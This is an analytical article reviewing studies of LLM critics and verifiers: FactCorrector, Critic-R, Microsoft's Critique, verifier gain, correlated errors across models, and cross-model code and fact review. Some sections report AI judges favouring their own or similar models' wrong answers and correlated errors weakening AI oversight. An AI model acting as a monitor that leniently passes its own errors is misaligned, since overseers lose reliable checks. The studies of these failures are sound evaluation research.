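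FactCorrector also had an advantage in the scoring, because its critic used the same assessment method and model that graded every method's output. If the model misread a source, FactCorrector would change the answer to match the misreading and get credit for it. The scores also depend heavily on which model does the grading. The original VELI5 answers had a precision of 78% when graded by Llama and 62% when graded by gpt-oss.

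A small human check found less favorable results. Annotators reviewed 30 VELI5 answers, which had on average 2.3 claims marked as incorrect and 4.4 marked as correct. FactCorrector properly corrected 67.4% of the incorrect claims and fully preserved 60.9% of the correct ones. Another 27.7% of the correct claims were missing or changed, and most of the rest were partly preserved. On average, FactCorrector fixed roughly one and a half errors per answer and lost or changed just over one correct claim. The margins of error are wide, at about 14 percentage points either way for the correction rate. The revised answers also tended to be longer than the originals, so they may contain new correct facts.

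Another test used 100 true claims, each paired with a passage that supported it and one that contradicted it. The right response was to change nothing. A judge model, DeepSeek-3.2, found that FactCorrector preserved the meaning of 87% of the claims with Mixtral, 78% with Granite, 66% with gpt-oss and 60% with Llama. RAC did better with gpt-oss and Llama, at 89% and 77%. These figures imply harm rates of 13% to 40% for FactCorrector when the evidence is evenly split between truth and falsehood. Some of the changes may have been mild, because the instructions encourage the reviser to report both versions, which the judge would have counted as a change of meaning. Real searches will usually return better evidence, but a popular falsehood or a widely copied error could produce a similar mix.

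### When most of the answer is already right

AskHist contains 200 questions from a Reddit history forum, with answers written by Llama-3.3-70B. Three of the four grading models rated the factual precision of these answers at 84% to 89%, so there were few errors to fix and corrections could introduce errors into the many claims that were already right. The table shows factual precision before and after correction.

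| Model | Before | CRITIC | RAC | From memory | With search results | FactCorrector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89% | 87% | 92% | 89% | 89% | 92% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 84% | 77% | 84% | 82% | 82% | 87% |
| Granite-4.0-small | 89% | 82% | 85% | 84% | 83% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69% | 67% | 77% | 42% | 67% | 67% |

CRITIC lowered precision with all four models. With Granite, it also cut the average answer from 17 claims to 9, so it probably removed about half of the correct claims. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attribute these results to the models not following CRITIC's instructions, and it might do better with the models and prompts it was designed for. The largest drop in precision, from 69% to 42%, came when gpt-oss rewrote answers from memory. Its rewrites averaged 42 claims, up from 18, and the searches found no support for most of them.

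The paper's table shows that RAC made the answers more factual with Llama and gpt-oss, which contradicts the claim in the text that every method except FactCorrector made them less factual. RAC's eight-point gain with gpt-oss was the largest on this test, while FactCorrector's score with that model fell by two points.

Results also varied widely from one answer to the next. The researchers measured each answer's relative gain, which is the change in precision divided by the average of the scores before and after correction. With Mixtral on AskHist, FactCorrector's mean gain was 0.02, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.19. On VELI5 the mean was 0.34, but the standard deviation was 0.46, so even there the average is a poor predictor of the gain for a particular answer.

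FactCorrector is supposed to reject any revision that doesn't raise precision, so an answer's precision, as FactCorrector measures it, should never fall. Yet with Granite, the average gain on AskHist was 0.00 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so some scores must have fallen. Either the experiments didn't apply the rule, or the assessor gives the same text different scores at different times. All ten numbers in the gpt-oss row also match Granite's, probably because of a copying error.

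### Training on corrections

A developer can avoid running an expensive critic on every answer by using its corrections as training data. FENCE, a method from 2025, trains the answering model on a critic's revisions. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues similarly trained a separate corrector, a small Granite model, on VELI5. It rewrites an answer in a single step, without searching.

On new VELI5 questions, the trained corrector achieved mean relative gains of 0.08 to 0.25, compared with 0.27 to 0.36 for the full method. Its gains on biographies were only −0.04 to 0.05, and it made AskHist answers clearly worse (−0.28) when gpt-oss was the grader. It had learned to correct answers like those in VELI5 from corrections that used evidence, but it no longer searched for evidence itself, so it had to rely on memory and couldn't look up facts about people it hadn't learned about.

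### Checking against a supplied text

The critic's job is simpler when it only has to check whether a single document supports a claim. In *Reasoning vs. Critic-Based Verification for Biomedical Relation Extraction with Large Language Models*, Assi, Karabadji and colleagues (2026) tested such a critic on 75 abstracts of medical papers. A model listed relations between genes, diseases and drugs, such as the association between a gene variant and a liver disease. The same model then acted as a critic and checked whether the abstract explicitly supported each relation. It looked for negation, speculation and relations stated in the wrong direction. The system deleted any relation the critic didn't mark as correct.

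With Llama-3.2, a small open model, the critic reduced false relations from 1,089 to 452. Precision and recall in the table are calculated on the final list, so recall is the share of real relations that the list contains.

| Set-up | False relations | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worked example, no critic | 1,089 | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| No worked example, with critic | 452 | 7.9% | 6.2% |
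| One worked example, no critic | 395 | 13.0% | 9.4% |
| One worked example, with critic | 234 | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The critic cut the number of false relations by 58.5%, from 1,089 to 452, but it also removed nearly a third of the correct ones. A single worked example in the prompt did better than the critic on every measure and didn't reduce recall. Assi and colleagues explain that many of the "false" relations were real ones under the wrong name. For example, the model had written "results in" where the answer key used "positive correlation". A better prompt prevented these naming errors, so the drop in false relations isn't a good measure of how much hallucination the critic caught.

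With the worked example, the critic still removed 41% of the remaining false relations, along with about 12% of the correct ones. This result is more useful, but 18% precision is still too low for most purposes.

The paper's most impressive result is for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose precision rose from 33.1% to 74.1%. The critic removed 92.6% of the model's 95 false relations, leaving about seven. Judging by the precision figures, the correct relations fell from about 47 to about 20, so the critic also deleted more than half of those. Recall, already only 7.4%, would have dropped to around 3%. Assi and colleagues compare this precision with that of supervised systems, which learn from hundreds of labelled documents, but those systems find far more of the relations.

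### Improving the search itself

A critic can also judge whether a search found what the model needed, before the model gives its answer. *Critic-R* (Alam, Salemi and Zamani, 2026) presents a system for questions that require several searches, such as those about a person whom the question describes but doesn't name. The answering model searches, reads the result and writes down its reasoning. A separate critic reads that reasoning for signs that the result was inadequate. If it finds any, it rewrites the query and the search runs again, for at most two attempts. The critic never judges the final answer, so *Critic-R* uses the word "critic" more loosely than the rest of the literature on critics does.

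Alam and colleagues also used the critic's verdicts to train the retriever, the component that selects passages. Passages accepted by the answering model served as good examples, and rejected passages served as bad ones. The table shows average accuracy on four sets of questions. The answering model has 14 billion parameters, and the critic, where there is one, has 72 billion.

| Set-up | Exact answers |
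|---|---|
| One passage per search, no critic | 34.7% |
| One passage, trained retriever, no critic | 37.9% |
| One passage, with critic | 39.0% |
| One passage, trained retriever and critic | 39.6% |
| Three passages, no critic | 40.0% |
| Five passages, no critic | 41.5% |

The critic added 4.3 points when the answering model read one passage per search. But reading three passages without the critic worked slightly better than reading one with it, and reading five was better still. The critic may also help when the model reads more passages, but a developer should first try increasing the number of passages, which takes less compute than adding a 72-billion-parameter critic.

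The paper's two headline figures also can't be compared directly, because they use different measures. The critic's relative improvement of 12.4% is for exact answers. The 10.9% for the critic combined with the trained retriever is for a score that gives credit for partly matching words. On exact answers, the combination did better than the critic alone, improving accuracy by 14%.

### Microsoft's Critique feature

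The best-known commercial critic of this type is part of Researcher, Microsoft's tool for writing long reports with citations. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, announced the critic in March under the name Critique. OpenAI's GPT plans the research, searches and writes a draft. Anthropic's Claude then checks whether the draft is complete, uses reliable sources and cites them precisely for every key claim. Claude also writes the improved report.

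Microsoft tested the feature on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks that researchers at Perplexity and elsewhere had published a month earlier. They adapted the tasks from real requests by users of Perplexity's research tool (*DRACO*, 2026). For each task, experts wrote about 39 criteria with different weights, and a judge model decides whether a report meets each one.

Critique's total score was 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research's, the best in the DRACO paper. However, the two products differ in their models, search tools and instructions as well as in whether they have a reviewer, and such differences can easily add up to seven points. Perplexity Deep Research, which runs on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 7.7 points higher than the same model with ordinary search and coding tools, according to the judge that Microsoft used.

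A better comparison is with Researcher before Microsoft added the second model. Against that version, Critique raised breadth and depth of analysis by 3.33 points, presentation by 3.04 and factual accuracy by 2.58. The post doesn't give a figure for citation quality but implies the gain was smaller. The total gain from Critique was probably no more than about 3.3 points, which would mean Researcher already had nearly four points of its advertised seven-point lead over Perplexity without it.

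The 2.58-point gain in factual accuracy is statistically solid, but DRACO's accuracy score mostly measures whether a report correctly states the facts that experts expected. On average, 20.1 of the 20.5 accuracy criteria per task award points for stating a particular fact correctly, and only 0.4 deduct points for an error. A false statement that the experts didn't anticipate usually doesn't lower the score. The score therefore rewards adding facts, unlike factual precision, which rewards deleting claims. Critique's improvement could come from corrected errors, added facts, or both. gauravanand attributes it to the reviewer challenging weak claims, but the score can't confirm that.

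Critique adds another pass over the draft, a detailed checklist, and a different model, so even the comparison with the earlier Researcher doesn't show that a second company's model was necessary. Microsoft's post doesn't report testing GPT as a reviewer of its own draft with the same instructions, or giving the original system the same amount of extra computation. A second look by any competent model might therefore explain most of the gain.

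The choice of judge also makes the results uncertain. Microsoft used GPT-5.2, the strictest of the three judges in the paper. It gave Perplexity's system 50.4 points, while Gemini 3 Pro gave it 70.5. All three judges ranked that system first. But GPT-5.2 comes from the company whose model wrote Researcher's drafts, and Microsoft reports Critique's results under that judge alone. Steel.dev, which keeps a public table of later DRACO results, warns that changing the judge moves scores by 10 to 25 points. The top entries in its table are Anthropic models scored by an Anthropic judge.

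In August, several months after Critique's launch, Microsoft's roadmap entry, *Critique in Researcher* (2026), still listed the general release as in development. Customers need a Copilot Premium licence, and administrators control access, according to Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026). Berry (2026), an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, judged that the feature may make first drafts more reliable but that experts still need to review the reports and check their sources.

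## Whether a good critic must be stronger, or different

Microsoft has Claude review GPT's reports, and GitHub picks a critic from another model family to avoid shared blind spots. Such a critic may help because it is more capable than the answering model, or because it makes different mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

If a critic's capability matters most, a developer should use the best model available, even to check that model's own answers. A cheaper model from another company could be the better critic if it matters more that the critic and the model it checks make different mistakes.

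Suppose an answering model gets 80 of 100 factual questions right, and a critic objects whenever its own answer differs. A stronger critic gets 95 right and gives the same wrong answers as the answering model on the other five, so it catches 15 of the 20 errors and raises no false alarms. Another critic is only 80% accurate, but its mistakes are unrelated to the answering model's. On average, it correctly answers 16 of the 20 questions the answering model got wrong, so it catches at least 16 errors. It also gets about 16 of the 80 questions the answering model got right wrong, and it raises a false alarm on each.

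A much weaker critic can therefore still be good at finding errors if it makes different mistakes from the model it checks, but this difference doesn't keep false alarms down. In practice, critics usually differ in both ability and the mistakes they make. When a developer replaces GPT with Claude as the reviewer, both change, so a better result doesn't show which change mattered.

### Verifier gain

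Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, proposed a measure of how much a critic's verdicts are worth to a particular answering model. Verifier gain is the accuracy of the answers a critic accepts minus the answering model's own accuracy. If the answering model is right with probability *a*, and the critic accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, then:

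verifier gain = *at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*) − *a*

If an answering model is right 60% of the time, and a critic accepts 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, then out of 100 answers the critic accepts 54 right ones and 12 wrong ones. The accepted answers are right 82% of the time (54 out of 66), a gain of about 22 points over the model alone. A more lenient critic that still accepts 90% of right answers but accepts 70% of wrong ones would accept 28 wrong answers, and the gain would fall to about 6 points.

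| Answering model's accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 30% | 82% | 22 points |
| 60% | 90% | 70% | 66% | 6 points |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 96% | 6 points |

In the last row, the strict critic checks answers from a better model, which leaves fewer errors to remove. Comparisons of how much critics improve accuracy therefore have to account for which model wrote the answers.

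Verifier gain is meant for systems that discard a rejected answer and try again until the critic accepts one. Lu and colleagues tested it on 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. It predicted which pairs would improve most, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

Verifier gain can badly overstate how much a critic helps with factual questions. If a model has wrongly learned that the Suez Canal opened in 1859 and gives that year every time, a critic can reject every attempt, but the user will still never see the correct year, 1869. The accuracy of the accepted answers rises only because the question is no longer counted among them. For errors like this, verifier gain measures the benefit only for a system that is allowed to decline to answer.

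### Thirty-seven models as critics

Lu and colleagues used 37 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek series, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The nine problem sets covered school and competition mathematics, Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common sense, and specialist knowledge in the natural and social sciences. Each critic, acting as a teacher marking a student's work, read a problem and an answer, reasoned about them, and labelled the answer "correct" or "incorrect".

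Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in the same series, and largest when they checked answers from another family. Models that solved more problems were generally more accurate critics, but they were also more likely than weaker models to accept wrong answers from themselves or others in their series. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from another family.

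Training Qwen models to reason widened the gap between how well they checked their own answers and how well they checked those of other model families. The training improved problem-solving by 8.2% on average for the Qwen2.5 series and 35.4% for Qwen3. Afterwards, the models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves, but they became better critics of other families' answers.

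Their explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while they answer, so a further check finds few additional errors. They searched the models' answers for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". Qwen3 used at least one such phrase in 96% of its answers and the DeepSeek models in 73%, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This pattern fits their explanation, but the phrases show only that a model appeared to check its work, and Kang and colleagues found that such checks rarely change the answer.

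This study is the broadest comparison of its kind, but it doesn't separate a critic's strength from its difference from the solver. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were the best solvers, so when they checked other families, they were mostly checking weaker models. Weaker models make more errors, and *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that critics detect those errors more easily than the errors of stronger models. A strong model checking itself has fewer errors to catch, and they are harder to detect, so it would have a smaller verifier gain even if it weren't lenient towards its own work, as in the last row of the table.

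The family labels are also rough. The "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so some of the cross-family pairs were closely related. In the comparison of models before and after reasoning training, a model and its reasoning-trained version also counted as different families. Both choices probably make family look less important than it is.

To measure difference more directly, Lu and colleagues compared the text of the models' solutions. The critic accepted more wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike, and across families the verifier gain also fell. Ability could explain part of this, because strong and weak models also write different solutions. The result held across families with another measure of similarity, based on how predictable the other model's text was to the critic, but within families the gain rose slightly with similarity.

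The type of problem mattered too. Critics helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and the two sets of mathematics problems. They helped less with matrix multiplication, where checking an answer mostly means redoing the calculation, and with specialist knowledge and common sense. This fits the weakness of critics that rely only on memory to check isolated facts, and suggests that choosing a critic from another family doesn't remove that weakness.

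### Measuring shared mistakes

Two models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, so it is better to measure how much their mistakes overlap than to infer it from who made them. Their rate of agreement is a misleading measure, because two accurate models agree on most questions just by being right.

If two independent models are each 90% accurate, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. Chance alone makes them right or wrong together 82% of the time. Suppose the observed figure is 94%. Error similarity, which researchers call error consistency, is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

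error similarity = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

A value of 0 means that the models fail together no more often than chance predicts, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same questions. In this example, each model gets 10 of every 100 questions wrong, and they both miss the same 7, whereas independent models would share only one mistake.

This measure counts two wrong answers as a match even if they are different, but the difference matters for a critic. If the draft wrongly gives 1859 for the canal and the critic's own answer is 1867, which is also wrong, the critic will object and the user will at least learn that the date is in doubt. A critic whose own answer is also 1859 will not object.

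Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, addressed this with a measure called CAPA (chance adjusted probabilistic agreement). It counts two models as disagreeing when they give different wrong answers. It also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option, so a model that puts 51% on an answer counts as less committed to it than one that puts 99% on it.

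If the two models above answer four-option questions and each puts all its probability on one answer, chance agreement becomes 81.3%, because two independent wrong answers match only a third of the time. Ordinary error similarity is 0.67 whether or not their wrong answers match, but CAPA is 0.68 if the models give the same wrong answer to all seven of the questions they both miss, and 0.41 if they match on only two.

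### Why other companies' models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models often make the same mistakes. They used two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 71 models and one from 349. When two models in the smaller collection were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In the larger collection, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

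In the smaller collection, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2.2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement rising by about 5.5 points if one model in a pair was one standard deviation more accurate than average, and by about 13.5 if both were. In the larger collection, a shared developer added 6.6 points and a shared underlying architecture another 7.6. The pair that agreed most, a Google model and one from the company Writer with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time.

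Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. On many questions, one wrong option is more tempting than the others. The answer key can also be wrong, so that two models that both answer correctly are counted as sharing an error. Both effects would be most visible among accurate models, because a larger share of the questions they miss have tempting wrong options or faulty keys.

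Goel and colleagues reached the same conclusion with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of this similarity. If the trend continues, upgrading both the answering model and the critic will reduce each model's mistakes, but the two will share a larger proportion of those that remain.

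The pattern also appears among newer models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how closely right and wrong answers coincided among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a mix of tests that these models find fairly easy, the average correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 between families. On the harder MMLU-Pro exam questions, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Choosing a critic from a different company would therefore only slightly reduce how closely its errors match those of the model it checks. In mathematics, all 67 models in a larger pool failed the same 17 of 330 problems.

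Models' errors overlap even more on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which model that would be.

Those results all concern answers, and models could in principle differ more in their criticisms. The evidence on that is thin. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from the Nature group of journals. Two criticisms of the same paper were similar 20.9% of the time when they came from different AI models, compared with 3.4% when they came from different human reviewers. This suggests that a panel of different AI models would offer less variety than a human panel, though some overlap is desirable because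 good reviewers should notice the same serious faults.

### Favouring similar answers

Shared mistakes also affect verdicts. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam questions. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%.

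Models similar to the judge also tend to be accurate, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation between similarity and score, which had averaged 0.84, dropped to between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge, and was generally lower for larger judges. They note that the remaining correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Showing that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse.

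Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so a model that gave the same wrong answer as the judge was marked correct. Judges then overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. A critic that checks a date from memory alone uses its own answer as the key in much the same way.

Another possible cause is self-preference, a model's tendency to choose its own answer over another model's. This is partly legitimate, because a strong model's answer is often better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with known answers to separate legitimate self-preference from the harmful kind, in which a model favours its own wrong answer. The harmful kind persisted mainly on questions the model was bad at.

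A simpler explanation for that finding is that a model that can't answer a question also can't judge answers to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on cases where a judge's own answer was worse than a competitor's. It replaced the judge's answer with one from a third model that was also worse than the competitor's. If the judge chose the replacement just as often, its earlier choice wasn't due to having written the answer.

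On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments. Llama 4 Scout, for example, had favoured its own wrong answers to reading questions 35.3% of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points of that remained after the control. Some models kept a larger bias, such as Gemma 2 9B, which retained 22.9 of its original 43.5 points on open-ended requests. The 2025 study found that having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduces harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found little evidence of this once they applied their control.

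When a model checks its own answers, the main problem is probably gaps in its knowledge, and any bias towards its own work is usually a smaller one. Switching to another company's model with equally large gaps would remove that bias, but it would help with the main problem only if the new model's gaps were different.

### Song's test of second reviews

Song tested whether a developer should pay for a second review by the same model or by a different one. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean. The reviewers were Claude itself and three outside models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash. Song later excluded 44 of the 900 review sessions because the call had failed or the records were of doubtful origin.

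In the main comparison, one review by Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude, each in a fresh session, together found 64, or 42.7%. The 14-point difference is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 22 points.

But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces where both GPT-5.4 reviews had worked, they found 52.4% of the errors, compared with 56.6% for the mixed pair, a gap that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, in which case replacing one of Claude's reviews with one of GPT-5.4's would help for that reason alone.

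The weaker outside models support this reading. In Song's test, GPT-5.4 found 58% of the planted factual errors when it also saw the original request, while Claude in a fresh session and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found 48%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found 35%. Coming from another company was not enough to make Flash, a lightweight model, a better reviewer than Claude.

There are some signs that using a different model as the critic also mattered. On the tutorials, all six set-ups with an outside reviewer scored higher than all four with Claude, but on code, Claude in a fresh session scored highest. A general difference in ability wouldn't produce that reversal. Still, the errors that Claude and GPT-5.4 missed were far from independent. If they had been independent, the two reviews together would have found about 64% of the errors.

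Asking the same reviewer again in the same conversation was the worst option. Its second report had an F1 of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a review in a fresh session, and no other set-up differed significantly from the fresh session. The reviewer was told to concentrate on parts it hadn't mentioned before, so its second report would naturally repeat fewer of the easy finds. But even across both reports, Claude found only 53 of the 150 errors in the run that Song used for the main comparison.

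Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms, or 9.4%, to gaps in the reviewer's own knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool didn't exist, apparently because it hadn't learned about it. These counts come from a keyword search, and nobody checked them by hand. A critic that relies only on memory and has older training data than the answering model will object to recent facts because of that difference.

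The main result has several other weaknesses:

- Claude's three runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison uses the best of them. In other combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% and pairs of Claude reviews between 30.0% and 42.7%.
- An automatic matcher decided which errors a review had found, partly by looking for Korean keywords. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews were in English, so it may have missed some of Claude's finds.
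- GPT-5.4 ran inside a coding tool that could read files, and Claude's reviews came from an earlier experiment whose original output no longer exists.

Song also reanalysed an older public set of error reports and found that adding an outside model improved recall by only 0.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

In a small part of the study concerning facts about the world, Song had Claude analyse 12 news articles that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had examined. Three models then each reviewed every analysis three times. GPT-5.4 found 33 of the 43 known errors, Claude 24 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 22. GPT-5.4 and Claude together found 37, but they had six reviews between them, and three more reviews by GPT-5.4 might have found some of the four extra errors. Precision was between 12.7% and 15.5% for all three models, so about six in every seven objections didn't match a known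 error.

### When the outside critic wins by objecting less

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) compares different critics on the same answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 math olympiad problems and got 52 right. It then reviewed its own answers, as did OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B. After each rejection, Flash-Lite revised its answer once.

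| Critic | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Repaired | Broken | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite (itself) | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Here the self-critic was too harsh on its own work, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found. It caught the most errors but also rejected 18 right answers, a third of the total. This did little damage only because Flash-Lite kept 15 of those answers. It changed the other three to wrong ones.

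In these counts, the best critic also depends on what happens after a rejection. When Flash-Lite reviewed its own answers, 83% of those it accepted were right (34 of 41), a verifier gain of 31 points. When gpt-oss-20b reviewed them, 71% of those it accepted were right (51 of 72), a gain of 19 points. By that measure Flash-Lite was its own best critic, but revising after gpt-oss-20b's critiques produced more right answers.

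Tanveer attributes the results to the critics' capability. But gpt-oss-20b also comes from a different company, and it may be better at olympiad problems than Flash-Lite. With only 100 problems, the difference in final accuracy between the two critics could also be due to chance. About 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which lowers both its recall and its false-alarm rate. The clearest result is for Llama, which can solve almost none of these problems and changed no answers, even though it differed from the answering model in company, size and ability.

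*Viva La Vida* (2026) makes a stronger claim for difference, also in mathematics. Its system searched for a solution to an open problem, and in three of twelve cases a Gemini critic approved a false proof that a GPT critic rejected. The paper credits the disagreement between the two critics with catching these errors. However, the GPT critic approved nothing in any of the twelve cases, so it would have stopped all three false proofs by itself. Its record also doesn't show that it can tell a valid proof from a false one.

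### Separating strength from difference

A fair test has each model check both its own errors and the other model's. Suppose models A and B catch these shares of each other's mistakes:

| Critic | Catches of A's errors | Catches of B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 60% |
| B | 65% | 45% |

The models catch 42.5% of their own errors on average and 62.5% of each other's. The 20-point gap comes from checking one's own work. It can't come from one model being a better critic or making errors that are easier to spot, because both averages include each model once as the critic and once as the source of the errors.

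*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind with questions about medical images. Six small models each judged the wrong answers of all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each critic was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a critic would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher for all six models when the answer was their own. For a critic that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, that would mean accepting roughly 78% to 93% of its own.

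This is the best evidence that difference matters apart from strength, at least for a model compared with itself, but it doesn't show that the critic has to come from another company. The likely cause is that checking an image amounts to answering the question again. When a model that had given a wrong answer tried again without seeing that answer, it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time.

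Changing the checking procedure can also provide some of the difference between critic and answerer. Jin and colleagues had the same model name the smallest visible detail that would decide between its answer and an alternative, then look for that detail with both answers hidden. This withdrew 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones. The procedure was selective, but it still withdrew about one right acceptance for every 2.6 wrong ones.

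*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) varied the critic's size and family separately, using 300 real factual claims, each with a fixed set of evidence passages. A judge model labelled each claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough information. In a separate procedure, models proposed quotations from the evidence, and an auditor decided what each quotation established without knowing which side it was meant to support. If the auditor's reading agreed with the proposal and passed fixed rules, the resulting verdict replaced the judge's.

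In the table, the models that proposed quotations were the same as the judge. Error similarity compares the replacement verdicts with the judge's.

| Judge | Auditor | Error similarity | Correct, judge alone | Correct, with auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 0.43 | 156 | 176 |
| Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B | 0.54 | 156 | 177 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 0.34 | 156 | 186 |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 0.65 | 186 | 195 |
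| Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 0.56 | 186 | 197 |

Switching to an auditor from another company made almost no difference. In this test, the large Qwen model's errors as a judge were more similar to those of Google's Gemma (an error similarity of 0.78) than to those of the smaller Qwen model (0.52).

The improvement was greatest when the small Qwen model audited the large Qwen judge. These two models also had the least similar errors, and Pavlíček and colleagues suggest that this difference was responsible. But the small model's strength at the task explains the improvement just as well. It was the better judge on this test, because the large model often declined to decide, and it reached 186 correct verdicts alone, the same number as the pair.

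The last row is better evidence that it helps for the critic to be different from the judge. The large Qwen model was a worse judge than the small one, yet it helped slightly more when auditing the small model's verdicts than the small model did when auditing its own. If strength were all that mattered, it should have helped less. The two results differ by only two claims, though, and even an auditor identical to the judge added nine correct verdicts, so much of the benefit came from examining one quotation at a time. All the models ran in compressed form with reasoning switched off, using a judge prompt that the researchers had developed with the small model. Newer or less restricted models might behave differently.

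None of these studies both compares critics matched for accuracy on ordinary factual questions and examines the answers revised after their critiques. Such an experiment would give the same drafts to four critics: the answering model itself, another model from its family, an equally accurate model from a different company, and a more accurate model from that second company. The first three should answer the same share of the questions correctly when tested alone. Comparing the answering model with the equally accurate outside model would then show how much it helps for the critic to be different, and comparing the two outside models would show most of how much it helps for the critic to be stronger. The researchers would also need to measure how similar each critic's errors are to the answering model's on those same questions, because the stronger outside model's errors might be less similar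 too.

Each critic should get the same number of reviews, and one option should be two reviews by the strongest critic, which Song's mixed pair did not convincingly beat. The experiment should run twice, once with the critics working from memory and once with all of them given the same search results. If an outside critic's advantage disappears when every critic has the same results, that advantage probably came from knowledge, which a search tool might supply more cheaply than a second model.

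## How a critic is picked from a pool of models

Developers who need a critic now have to choose one without an experiment like that. The table lists six ways to choose, starting with those that need the least testing.

| Rule | Procedure | Data needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pairing | Choose one critic in advance and keep it | None | One critic call per answer | The pairing stays after one of the models changes |
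| Top general model | Use the leader of a general benchmark | Published scores | One call to an expensive model | A model that answers well may check badly |
| Top critic | Use the leader of a critique benchmark | Published scores | One critic call per answer | The benchmark contains other models' errors |
| Best partner | Test each candidate on the answering model's own answers | A few hundred labelled answers | Labelling and test runs | Luck decides between close candidates |
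| Router | Train a model to choose a critic for each question | Many questions, with every critic's result on each | Training, plus a routing call per question | The router misjudges which questions are hard |
| Panel | Run several critics and combine their flags | Labelled answers, to set the combining rule | One call per critic | The critics miss the same errors |

Microsoft and Critic-R each use a fixed pairing. Microsoft has Claude review GPT's reports, and Critic-R pairs a 72-billion-parameter critic with a 14-billion-parameter answering model.

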